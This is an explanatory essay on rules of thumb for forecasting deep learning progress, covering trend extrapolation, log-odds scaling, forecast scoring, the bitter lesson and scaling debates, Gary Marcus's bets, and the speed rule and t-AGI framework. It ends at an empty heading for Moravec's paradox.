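# Simple rules for forecasting deep learning progress and how well they have worked

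## What these rules predict and how they are scored

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a computer adjusts a large network of numbers until the network does well on examples. Nearly all prominent AI systems of the 2020s, including chatbots, are built this way. They have improved so fast that governments, companies and researchers want to know what they will be able to do in one year or in ten, but nobody has a tested theory for predicting this. Many forecasters therefore use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that turn one or two known facts into a forecast. Examples include extending the line on a graph, betting on general learning methods over hand-built ones, expecting machines to do first what people do quickly, and assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

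The classic success comes from chess. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recount how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook. The line correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other early forecasts did poorly, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect the problem was what they tried to predict, since "machine intelligence" has no universally accepted scale like the one for chess ratings.

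### Training, compute, loss and benchmarks

A deep network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Text or images enter as numbers and pass through layers of simple units, each layer working on the output of the one before, and the last layer produces a guess. In a language model, the guess is a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). During training, the computer compares this guess with the actual next word, works out which direction to move each weight to make that word more probable, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Programmers write this procedure, but not the grammar or facts that the weights come to encode.

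Loss measures how wrong a model's guesses are. For a single word, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives 0. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field published that February, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers first pre-train a model, then train it further on selected examples and by rewarding good answers. More of the recent gains have come from this later stage and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before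 answering. Pre-training compute therefore accounts for less of the progress than it used to.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. The forecasting literature often uses MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest that seems achievable. If the top scores are close together but low, the paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

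Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. On a test of 10,000 questions, for example, the best model might score 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The formula deliberately shrinks large tests and counts these 10,000 questions as only 100, so the uncertainty is 3.4 points, R is about 0.6 and the index is 0.70, just inside the band for high saturation. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 reached that band. Counting all 10,000 questions would cut the uncertainty in this example to a third of a point and the index to practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of the shrinking, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but most benchmarks moved to a different band. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore less certain than the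 finding that some are more saturated than others. A forecaster who extends a trend on a saturated benchmark will see it go flat for reasons that have little to do with the models.

### Five different targets

People who forecast "AI progress" may be predicting any of five things: inputs, such as compute, chips and spending; the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet; benchmark scores; the date of a milestone, such as the first program to beat a world champion; or practical effects, such as changes in productivity and employment.

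A rule that forecasts one target well does not necessarily forecast another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the usual formulas for compute would suggest, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway. The report also warns that a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. A capability can exist long before it has large effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it measurably changes society. It points out that American factories took two to four decades to get the full productivity gains from electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects human-level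 AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 could both be right.

### Levels, trends and causes

The simplest forecast is that the next case will look like the last few. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who has run several forecasting exercises on AI, calls this the zeroth-order approximation in his course text *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*. Other forecasters use the terms "base rate" or "reference class". If a student's last three homework assignments took between 12 and 16 hours, they should plan for about 14 hours on the next one, even if they expect it to take seven. A first-order forecast assumes instead that the recent rate of change will continue. The names come from calculus, where the crudest approximation to a curve is a flat line (zeroth order) and the next crudest is a sloping line (first order).

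Trends and base rates often contradict each other. In February 2020, the trend in Covid cases correctly pointed to upheaval, while the base rate for lockdowns pointed to none. Tesla's revenue grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020. If that continued, the company would make up more than half of the American economy by 2035, and here Steinhardt sides with the base rate for the economy. He leaves the general question of how to choose as an exercise for his students, but his examples suggest checking whether the growing quantity would hit a hard limit within the forecast period. Tesla's revenue would hit one, while Covid in March 2020 was still far from running out of people to infect.

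Both kinds of forecast are heuristics, since neither requires knowing why anything happens. A causal model, by contrast, breaks the outcome into its supposed causes, estimates each, and combines the estimates. Steinhardt made both a trend forecast and a causal forecast in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, when the best score on MATH was 50.3%. For the trend forecast, he took the average gain since March 2021, 2.9 points a month, and guessed that progress would slow to 60% of that pace, as it had on other benchmarks after a first big jump. This gave 71% a year later. For the causal forecast, he estimated the effects of possible improvements one at a time. A better way of choosing among several attempted answers might add 8 points, more mathematical training text 5, and a better-trained underlying model 4. With other improvements included, he put the likely gain at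 21 points, which also gives 71%. The actual score was 69.6%. The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people produced both in an hour's meeting and the 60% was a guess. The trend forecast needed only two data points and one judgement about slowing down, while the causal forecast needed a judgement for every item. In larger causal models, a modest change to one uncertain parameter can move a predicted date by decades.

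### Logarithms and log-odds

The rule "extend the line" requires a graph on which the data form a straight line. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 3,125-fold in five years, and on an ordinary axis the last year takes up four-fifths of the height. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so compute rises by the same distance each year and the points form a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also uses a logarithmic scale for time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete.

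Benchmark scores need something else, because they cannot go above 100%. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve: slow while nearly all the tasks are too hard, fast through the middle, slow again when only the hardest are left. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where p is the score as a fraction, C the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and a the steepness of the curve. Rearranged, the formula becomes

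ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. If capability rises at a steady rate, the log-odds rise in a straight line, but the score does not.

On this scale a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 (from −3.89 to −3.18), and a rise from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81 (from −2.20 to −1.39). They are nearly the same amount of progress, although one is two percentage points and the other ten. By symmetry, going from 96% to 98% is also a step of 0.71, since it halves the errors just as going from 2% to 4% doubles the successes. Suppose now that a benchmark's best score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, and that another's goes from 40% to 60%. Straight lines through each pair of scores lead to very different places:

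| Years later | After 2% and 4%, line in points | After 2% and 4%, line in log-odds | After 40% and 60%, line in points | After 40% and 60%, line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 8% | 15% | 100% | 88% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% | 120% | 94% |
| 5 | 14% | 60% | 160% | 99% |

A forecaster who extended a straight line through the scores in percentage points would expect the first benchmark to take decades to saturate and the second to reach an impossible score in three years.

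Log-odds is the better scale, but using it doesn't correct a bad estimate of the slope. Steinhardt's rate of 2.9 points a month, extended with no slowdown, would have put MATH at 85.1% in June 2023. A straight line in log-odds through the same two scores gives about 88%, which is even further from the actual 69.6%. Almost all of the rise between those two scores came from one model, Google's Minerva, so they didn't establish a steady rate on either scale.

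Using log-odds also raises practical problems. On a four-option test, blind guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 30% is only about 7% of the way from guessing to perfection. Epoch AI rescales such scores before fitting a curve. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) moves them slightly inwards before converting them. Noise at both ends of the scale is a more serious problem. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between 2% and 4% is two right answers, which may be luck, and the log-odds scale magnifies the difference whether or not it reflects progress. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* illustrates the problem at the top end with Epoch AI's capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. A result of 50% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test would fix a model's place on the index to within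 0.75 points, while a result of 95% would fix it only to within 4 points.

Capability has no natural unit, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale the analyst picked. A forecaster can still check whether straight lines on that scale have predicted later scores.

### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster predicts that the best score on a benchmark will be 60% in December and it turns out to be 75%, the error, forecast minus outcome, is −15 points. A negative error means the forecast was too low. Over several forecasts, the direction and size of the errors need separate averages. Errors of −15, +5, −10 and −4 have a mean of −6, which shows that the forecasts were too low on average, and a mean absolute error of 8.5, which shows how far off they typically were. For quantities that double regularly, the ratio of forecast to outcome is more informative than the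 difference, and it can be converted into time. A forecast of two hours against an outcome of eight is two doublings too low, which is one year of progress if the doubling time is six months.

A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, so careful forecasters give percentiles. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a score below 52%, a 50% chance of one below 60% and a 90% chance of one below 75%, then an actual score of 75% falls at the 90th percentile. Steinhardt graded his own forecasts this way in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. MATH came in at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. One outcome above the 90th percentile proves little, because one in ten should land there, but several are evidence that the forecasts are too low. Eight or more outcomes out of ten would land above the forecaster's median by luck about one time in eighteen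 if the questions were independent. In AI they seldom are, because one strong new model can raise the scores on every benchmark at once.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster gives three milestones probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 of arriving by the end of the year, and only the first arrives. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.16. Probabilities of 0.5 for all three would have scored 0.25, and probabilities of 0 would have scored 0.33.

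Those comparisons are needed to interpret the score, because 0.16 may be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026), a study of which companies chatbots name, required its main predictor to beat a constant, the overall rate and each brand's own history. For benchmark scores, the standard baseline is "no change", a zeroth-order forecast that repeats the latest value. This baseline can perform respectably. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested it on a related problem, how a fixed model's scores drift as the test material gets newer. Repeating last year's score cut the mean absolute error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. With monthly data, repeating the latest score cut the error by about a fifth, and all five of the more elaborate methods did better still.

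Progress from one model to the next is different, because the best score on record can never fall. A forecast of "no change" is therefore either exactly right or too low, and in a fast-moving field almost any forecast of improvement will beat it. "The same gain as last year" is harder to beat. If the benchmark above had stood at 40% a year earlier, that baseline would have predicted 70% and missed by 5 points. The forecaster missed by 15 points, which is better than the 20-point miss for "no change" but worse than the miss for repeating last year's gain.

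A rule can be scored only if it comes with a date and a threshold. "General methods win in the end" has neither, even if it is true, so when a hand-built system is ahead, a believer can answer that the end has not come yet. To make such a rule scorable, somebody has to name the test, the level, the deadline and the systems that count. Steinhardt's MATH question asked for the highest score that an eligible model had reached by 30 June, in a published paper or a laboratory's official announcement, with no training on the test set. Even these terms left room for argument. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3%, and a reader asked why it should not count. The answer was that a comment under the question had ruled out calculators since early 2022.

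Artificial general intelligence is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Because it is hard to judge exactly when such a system exists, forecasting platforms ask about a list of concrete tests instead. Sarma and colleagues point out that this list is narrower than the idea and therefore easier to satisfy, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys that ask about broader definitions.

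## The claim that general learning methods keep winning

The broadest rule in AI forecasting is that general methods, which improve as they get more computing power and data, eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of the task. In everyday use, the rule is to bet that deep learning will do what sceptics say it cannot. Many AI researchers hold this view, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

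### Four versions

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of this claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods that can use massive computation win in the long run, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Over the few years of a typical project, the available compute hardly changes, so researchers get better results by building in what they know about the task. Over a longer period, compute grows enormously, the built-in knowledge becomes a hindrance, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to teams whose statistical methods used less of this knowledge and much more computation.

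Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, dates his "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" to 2017. He restated it in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. On this view, clever techniques matter little, and about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling (such as predicting the next word or reaching a rewarded goal), and two conditions that keep the arithmetic in a large network stable.

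Shortly before co-founding OpenAI in 2015, Ilya Sutskever told Amodei, "The models, they just want to learn." The remark encouraged Amodei, who recalled it in 2023 in Patel's interview *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He took the metaphor to mean that a network will improve at almost anything if it has good data, enough capacity and stable arithmetic. On this view, when a network fails, the researcher should look for an obstacle before concluding that the method lacks something essential. Amodei had already seen such improvement in speech recognition, where adding layers and training for longer kept helping, and he later saw it in video games and robotics.

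The most ambitious version of the claim came from the writer Gwern Branwen, in response to OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) proposes that intelligence needs only simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and much the same design. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it.

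Amodei regards his hypothesis as basically the same as Sutton's, but Sutton's could be true even if Amodei's were false. If neural networks permanently stopped improving and an enormous search program overtook them, Branwen would be wrong, and Amodei probably would be too. Sutton would still be right, because his lesson covers search as well as learning and he doesn't claim that any particular method will reach human level. Sutton says learning played little part in the program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Sutskever's remark is narrower than any of these claims, since it is mainly advice about what to suspect when a network performs badly.

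### The argument and its premises

Together, these ideas give an argument for betting on deep learning:

1. General methods keep getting better as they receive more compute and data.
2. Compute and data keep growing.
3. Deep learning has often acquired abilities that critics thought would require some missing ingredient.
4. So when someone claims that deep learning cannot do X, bet against the claim.

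Language models are good evidence that more compute and data keep helping. Branwen had thought that the gains might fade by about 100 billion weights, but GPT-3's loss stayed on the same curve as that of smaller models. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning now shows the same regularity, with scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rising with the logarithm of training time. At that rate, if training ten times as long adds ten points, adding ten more takes a hundred times the original training time.

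People outside the laboratories have less evidence about reinforcement learning. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel complained that nobody had published a well-fitted trend for it. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a gain comparable to one GPT generation would require about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Even if that compute grew fivefold a year, as it recently has for the largest training runs, the increase would take more than eight years.

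Some general methods also use compute much better than others. Amodei said in 2023 that older network designs, which have trouble connecting a word with text far back in a document, would have improved at a different rate. The image-recognition networks that Sutton praises keep at least one built-in assumption, convolution, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. So researchers still have to find designs that scale, and the ones forecasters now talk about are those that did.

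Sutton attributes the growth in compute to Moore's law, which explains only part of it. In its classic form, Moore's law doubles the number of transistors on a chip every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth in training compute therefore depends heavily on developers buying more chips and running them for longer, which they can stop doing. Amodei also listed running out of data among the ways that scaling could fail, although he didn't expect it, and Sutskever now says that the supply for pre-training is clearly finite. Reinforcement learning partly eases this shortage, because a model can produce thousands of attempts at a programming problem and a computer can check them. A plan for a mission to Mars is harder to check, and Amodei's remaining doubts concern tasks of that kind.

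The premise about missing ingredients is the hardest to assess, because developers did more than enlarge their models. After GPT-3, they also trained models on people's judgements of which answers were better, and in 2024 they began turning them into reasoning models. If those steps count as ordinary engineering within deep learning, the premise is largely true. If they count as new ingredients, some of the critics were right that something was missing and overestimated only how hard it would be to add.

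### Direction without dates

The rule predicts that an approach that improves with compute will eventually outperform a rival that depends on hand-written knowledge. It also implies that a failure by today's model is weak evidence about how models with much more compute will perform.

The claim can't be used to predict when learning methods will win or the order in which models will gain abilities. Sutton notes that the pattern in Go came 20 years after the one in chess, but a reader in 1997 could not have used his argument to work out whether the gap would be five, 20 or 50 years. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that developers could sometimes predict a model's loss to several significant figures, but not when it would learn arithmetic or programming. He had been wrong about the order himself. Models were already close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, but they still made silly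 mistakes in fairly simple proofs.

Some of this surprise comes from how ability is measured. According to Amodei, the probability that a model gives to the right answer in an addition problem may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand (from −13.8 to −6.9 in log-odds) while its test score stays at zero. A developer who can see these probabilities has some warning, but the general rule provides no warning and no estimate of what the ability will cost.

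Believers who gave dates have often been too early. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. That is a fact about jobs, so it doesn't settle whether Hinton was wrong about accuracy. When Elon Musk guessed that AI would soon be smarter than any human, Marcus offered to bet that this wouldn't happen by the end of 2025, in an open letter titled *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and he would have won.

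### What became of the claims of 2022

Marcus is the best-known critic of the rule. In his March 2022 essay he argued that scaling laws are only observations, which may stop holding, and that they measure how well models predict words, not how well they comprehend them. He cited research in which larger models faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He thought AI would very likely need symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules that operate on symbols as algebra operates on x and y. One of his examples was a story in which someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

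Specific failures like this one tended to disappear quickly. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, found that a later version of GPT-3 correctly answered four of six prompts that the original had failed. Marcus conceded the improvement in his reply *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, but passed on an objection from his co-author Ernest Davis that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he couldn't see any new mistakes. The objection is sound, because a model whose answers vary by chance will pass some of the questions it failed before, even if it is no better.

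Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. A better test came from image generators, which in 2022 often muddled prompts that described several objects. A reader called Vitor thought that fixing this would require an internal model of the world. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix it, and described the resulting bet in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He won in 2025, after about three years, much longer than he had expected the fix to take.

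Marcus's doubts about deep learning's ability to reason have held up poorly. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and proved famous open conjectures in 2026. His doubts that larger models alone would be enough have held up better, since reasoning improved so much only after developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning. Reliability also remained a problem for longer than reasoning did. In November 2025 Sutskever described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one and, when told about the second, brings back the first.

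The claim about symbols is difficult to settle. In his June 2022 essay *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90% and that it would need symbol manipulation at 80%. Alexander's figures were 60% and 34%. Marcus said that a language model would count in his favor if it were one component of a larger system with a memory for storing and retrieving symbolic statements. Today's agents write notes to files and run ordinary programs, so he has some grounds for claiming a win. Alexander could answer that the network learned to use these tools and that nobody wrote its knowledge by hand.

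Marcus's most useful predictions are in his May 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, where he predicted five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters, conflicts and motives | Depends on the standard, since the letter sets no pass mark |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Models can take in a whole novel at once, but "reliably" has no threshold |
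| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Open, and probably the furthest off |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories, but "bug-free" is a much stricter test |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Achieved for very hard proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem |

Marcus loses if AI manages at least three of the five tasks. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do so, which makes the bet easier for him to win. A later bet between Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage kept the film task but dropped cooking and other physical work, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. That was sensible, because in December 2025, according to Patel, developers were still visiting a thousand homes to collect data for robots that pick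 up dishes and fold laundry.

### Does progress need a new paradigm?

A critic can accept all these successes and still think the current approach will stop short of general intelligence. Sutskever now holds a version of this view. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said research was now coming back. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise dramatically worse than people. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

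This is less of a retreat from "they just want to learn" than it sounds, because Sutskever wants a better learning method, not hand-written knowledge. In the same interview, he teased Patel for a lack of faith in deep learning. He also pointed out that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed more than 64 graphics chips from 2017. New ideas can therefore be tested with little computing power, though they may need much more later. His company, Safe Superintelligence, gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). His claim about a hundredfold increase is still untested. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would reach that scale around autumn 2028.

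Alexander replies differently to people who think a new paradigm is needed, arguing that it might come soon. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) noted that the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen. Assuming that each would last about as long again before an equally important successor arrived, he estimated a 25% chance that the transformer's successor would come within three years and deep learning's within five. He added that laboratories already own the computers a new method would need, so it could take over roughly where the old one had stopped.

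The reply is a good argument against assuming that anything requiring a new paradigm is many decades away, but it doesn't show that there is a 25% chance of general intelligence in three to five years. The next discovery as important as the transformer might not solve the problem holding AI back, and two or three more such discoveries might be needed after it.

Patel objected in December 2025 that laboratories were paying for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that general intelligence was not close if they weren't. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that training a model for that would be easy. Patel argued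 that a human worker doesn't need a special training programme for every such task, and that most jobs contain hundreds of them.

Amodei answers that the environments are meant to produce general ability. The first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expects the same from reinforcement learning as it spreads from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. Patel reasonably asked why anyone should build so many environments if models can already adapt quickly to whatever is in their prompt. Part of the answer, which Patel accepts, is that teaching a common skill once takes less effort than having every copy learn it separately. However, teaching common skills doesn't help a model learn the habits and records of one particular company.

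Patel has since changed his forecast. In December 2025 he thought it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build general intelligence. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers had convinced him that similar progress in AI research would soon follow. The change shows how much weight one well-informed critic gives to the year's results, but his new forecast has not yet been tested.

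Patel's objection stems from the problem of sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. Language models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. One explanation is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He suspects that people have a better way of learning. Amodei calls the difference a real puzzle but thinks it probably doesn't matter, because a network starts from random weights and its training has to supply some of what evolution gave people.

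How much inefficient learning matters seems to depend on the task. In tasks like programming, where practice is easy to arrange and a computer can mark the results, developers can make up for it with more attempts. This is much harder when every example requires a robot, a home visit or a company's private files. A forecaster who hears that deep learning cannot do X should ask how anyone would generate a million graded attempts at X. If there is an easy way, betting against the sceptic is much safer.

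### Can the rule fail?

Sutton doubts that language models are a clear case of his "bitter lesson". In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and said that this would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Supporters of language models can also credit general methods if those models keep winning, so the lesson doesn't help predict which outcome to expect.

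The same difficulty arises when hand-built systems win. In December 2021, a program based on symbol manipulation beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one in a contest at NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. Marcus took this as a reason to reconsider symbol manipulation. But the result is also consistent with Sutton's account, which holds that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Someone who accepts that account could make the next such contest a test of it by predicting that a learned system will lead once the largest training runs have grown a thousandfold, which takes a little over four years at recent rates.

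Hindsight affects the choice of examples as well. Sutton lists four fields in which general methods won but doesn't say how he chose them or how many others he considered. Marcus offers spell-checking as a mixed case. Records of how millions of users corrected themselves made many hand-written spelling rules unnecessary, yet practical spell-checkers tend to use both user corrections and hand-written rules. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of disputed tasks drawn up before anyone knew the results, and such lists are rare.

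Sceptics can protect their claims in the same way. Marcus promised to admit his error if "GPT-10" could understand whole novels and films, but only if it was just a larger version of GPT-3. No leading developer builds models like that any more, so he may never have to admit it. He later described his 2022 essay to Communications of the ACM as an argument that scaling would not lead to general intelligence, a claim with no deadline, although the essay had also suggested that diminishing returns might already be setting in. His list for 2029 is a much better test because it names the tasks and the year, leaving room for argument mainly over how well a machine has to do them.

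## Rules about which tasks fall first

Forecasters have three rules of thumb for which tasks deep learning will master next, which give an order but no dates. The speed rule predicts that tasks people can do in a moment will come first. Moravec's paradox implies that tasks people find effortless will come last. The verifiability rule predicts that tasks whose answers a computer can check will come first. People usually do effortless things quickly, so the speed rule and Moravec's paradox often give opposite answers.

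### The speed rule

The speed rule comes from an argument about slow neurons, which Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (2015), set out roughly like this:

1. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. People can recognise a face or an object in about 0.1 seconds.
3. In that time a neuron can fire only about ten times, so the brain must reach its answer in about ten steps, however many neurons work side by side at each step.
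4. Each layer of an artificial network also carries out one step, with many units working side by side.
5. So a large network with ten layers can do anything that a person can do in 0.1 seconds.

Sutskever argued that if even one person in the world can do something very complicated in a fraction of a second, that is strong evidence that a neural network could do it too. The network wouldn't have to be impossibly large, since the brain isn't.

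The weakest step is the comparison between a neuron and an artificial unit, because a real neuron may do much more each time it fires. Sutskever acknowledged this and added that it might equally do less. A University of Hong Kong course page raises the same problem with an older version of the argument. Pressing "print" is one step for the user but a great many for the computer, so a count of steps means little unless we know how big each step is. Still, the error would have to be fairly large to matter. If one firing did the work of two layers, a 0.1-second task would need 20 layers, and the best image-recognition networks already had 20 to 25 when Sutskever wrote.

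Even if the argument is right, it only shows that suitable weights exist. Training still has to find them, and Sutskever gave an example of how that can fail. He tried to teach a network to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It learned to do this for strings of 25 and 29 digits but never for 31, although a fairly small network can represent the solution for all three lengths. He argued that training starts from crude correlations and builds on them, and that this task has none, since knowing 30 of the 31 digits gives no clue to the answer.

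Training was the obstacle for a long time. In an interview reproduced in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever recalled that in the mid-2000s researchers widely believed that nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers. Their attempts failed because they started with weights that were too small. Each layer multiplies the signal by its weights, and if every layer halves the signal, only about a thousandth of it is left after ten. Changing the input then hardly changes the output, so training can't get started. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said he became convinced in 2010, when James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch. The argument about neurons was much older. Sutskever told the interviewer David Beyer in 2015 that he had seen it in a paper from the early 1980s, so a forecaster could have used it to pick the right tasks about 30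 years before networks could be trained to do them.

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Andrew Ng (2016) gave business managers a looser version. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. By Sutskever's count, a second allows 100 steps rather than ten, but Ng was generalising from experience and didn't rely on an argument about neurons. He added that the task must have enough data, and that a speech-recognition system, for example, needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed recordings.

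Ng's rule doesn't cover tasks that take longer than a second. Readers who took it as a limit on what AI could do would have missed most of what came next. Ege Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that Ng's table of what AI could do in 2016 had no entry for question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

Sutskever had a better idea of how the limit might move. He told Beyer that a network gets its power from the number of steps it takes in sequence, and that models able to take more steps should be even more successful. Reasoning models take more steps by writing out their working. Each new word requires another pass through all the layers, which can draw on the words already written. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words has taken about a million steps in sequence, so the old limit of ten or 100 steps no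 longer applies.

Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, replaced the fixed limit with a variable one. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-minute AGI can answer questions about a short passage, a one-hour AGI can sit exams and do most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI can found a startup or make a new scientific discovery. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. The time-horizon measure later quantified a similar idea.

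He argued that the longer a task runs, the further a model gets from the situations in its training data, and the more likely it is to make mistakes. Each attempt at a long task also takes more compute and time, so developers can collect fewer attempts for training. He speculated that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, which implied that AI would carry out plans lasting several days by around 2029 or 2030. He was also more than 50% confident that by the end of 2025 AI would build whole apps on its own, though not the most complex ones, and that the best people would still be ahead at scientific breakthroughs and ordinary manual labour. The forecasts for apps and manual labour held up well, but the one for breakthroughs was out of date within a year, at least in mathematics.

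Readers of Ngo's post objected that two tasks that take a person the same time can be very different. One had spent a month or two working out the principles of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He thought language models would never manage that without new algorithms, but expected them to soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person about a month. Ngo replied that he didn't expect models to become capable of all one-month tasks at the same time, only closer together than people would otherwise think. The same reader pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second because he has spent decades on the subject. The time a person takes to answer doesn't include the time spent learning how, and a network also has to learn how.

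### Moravec's paradox

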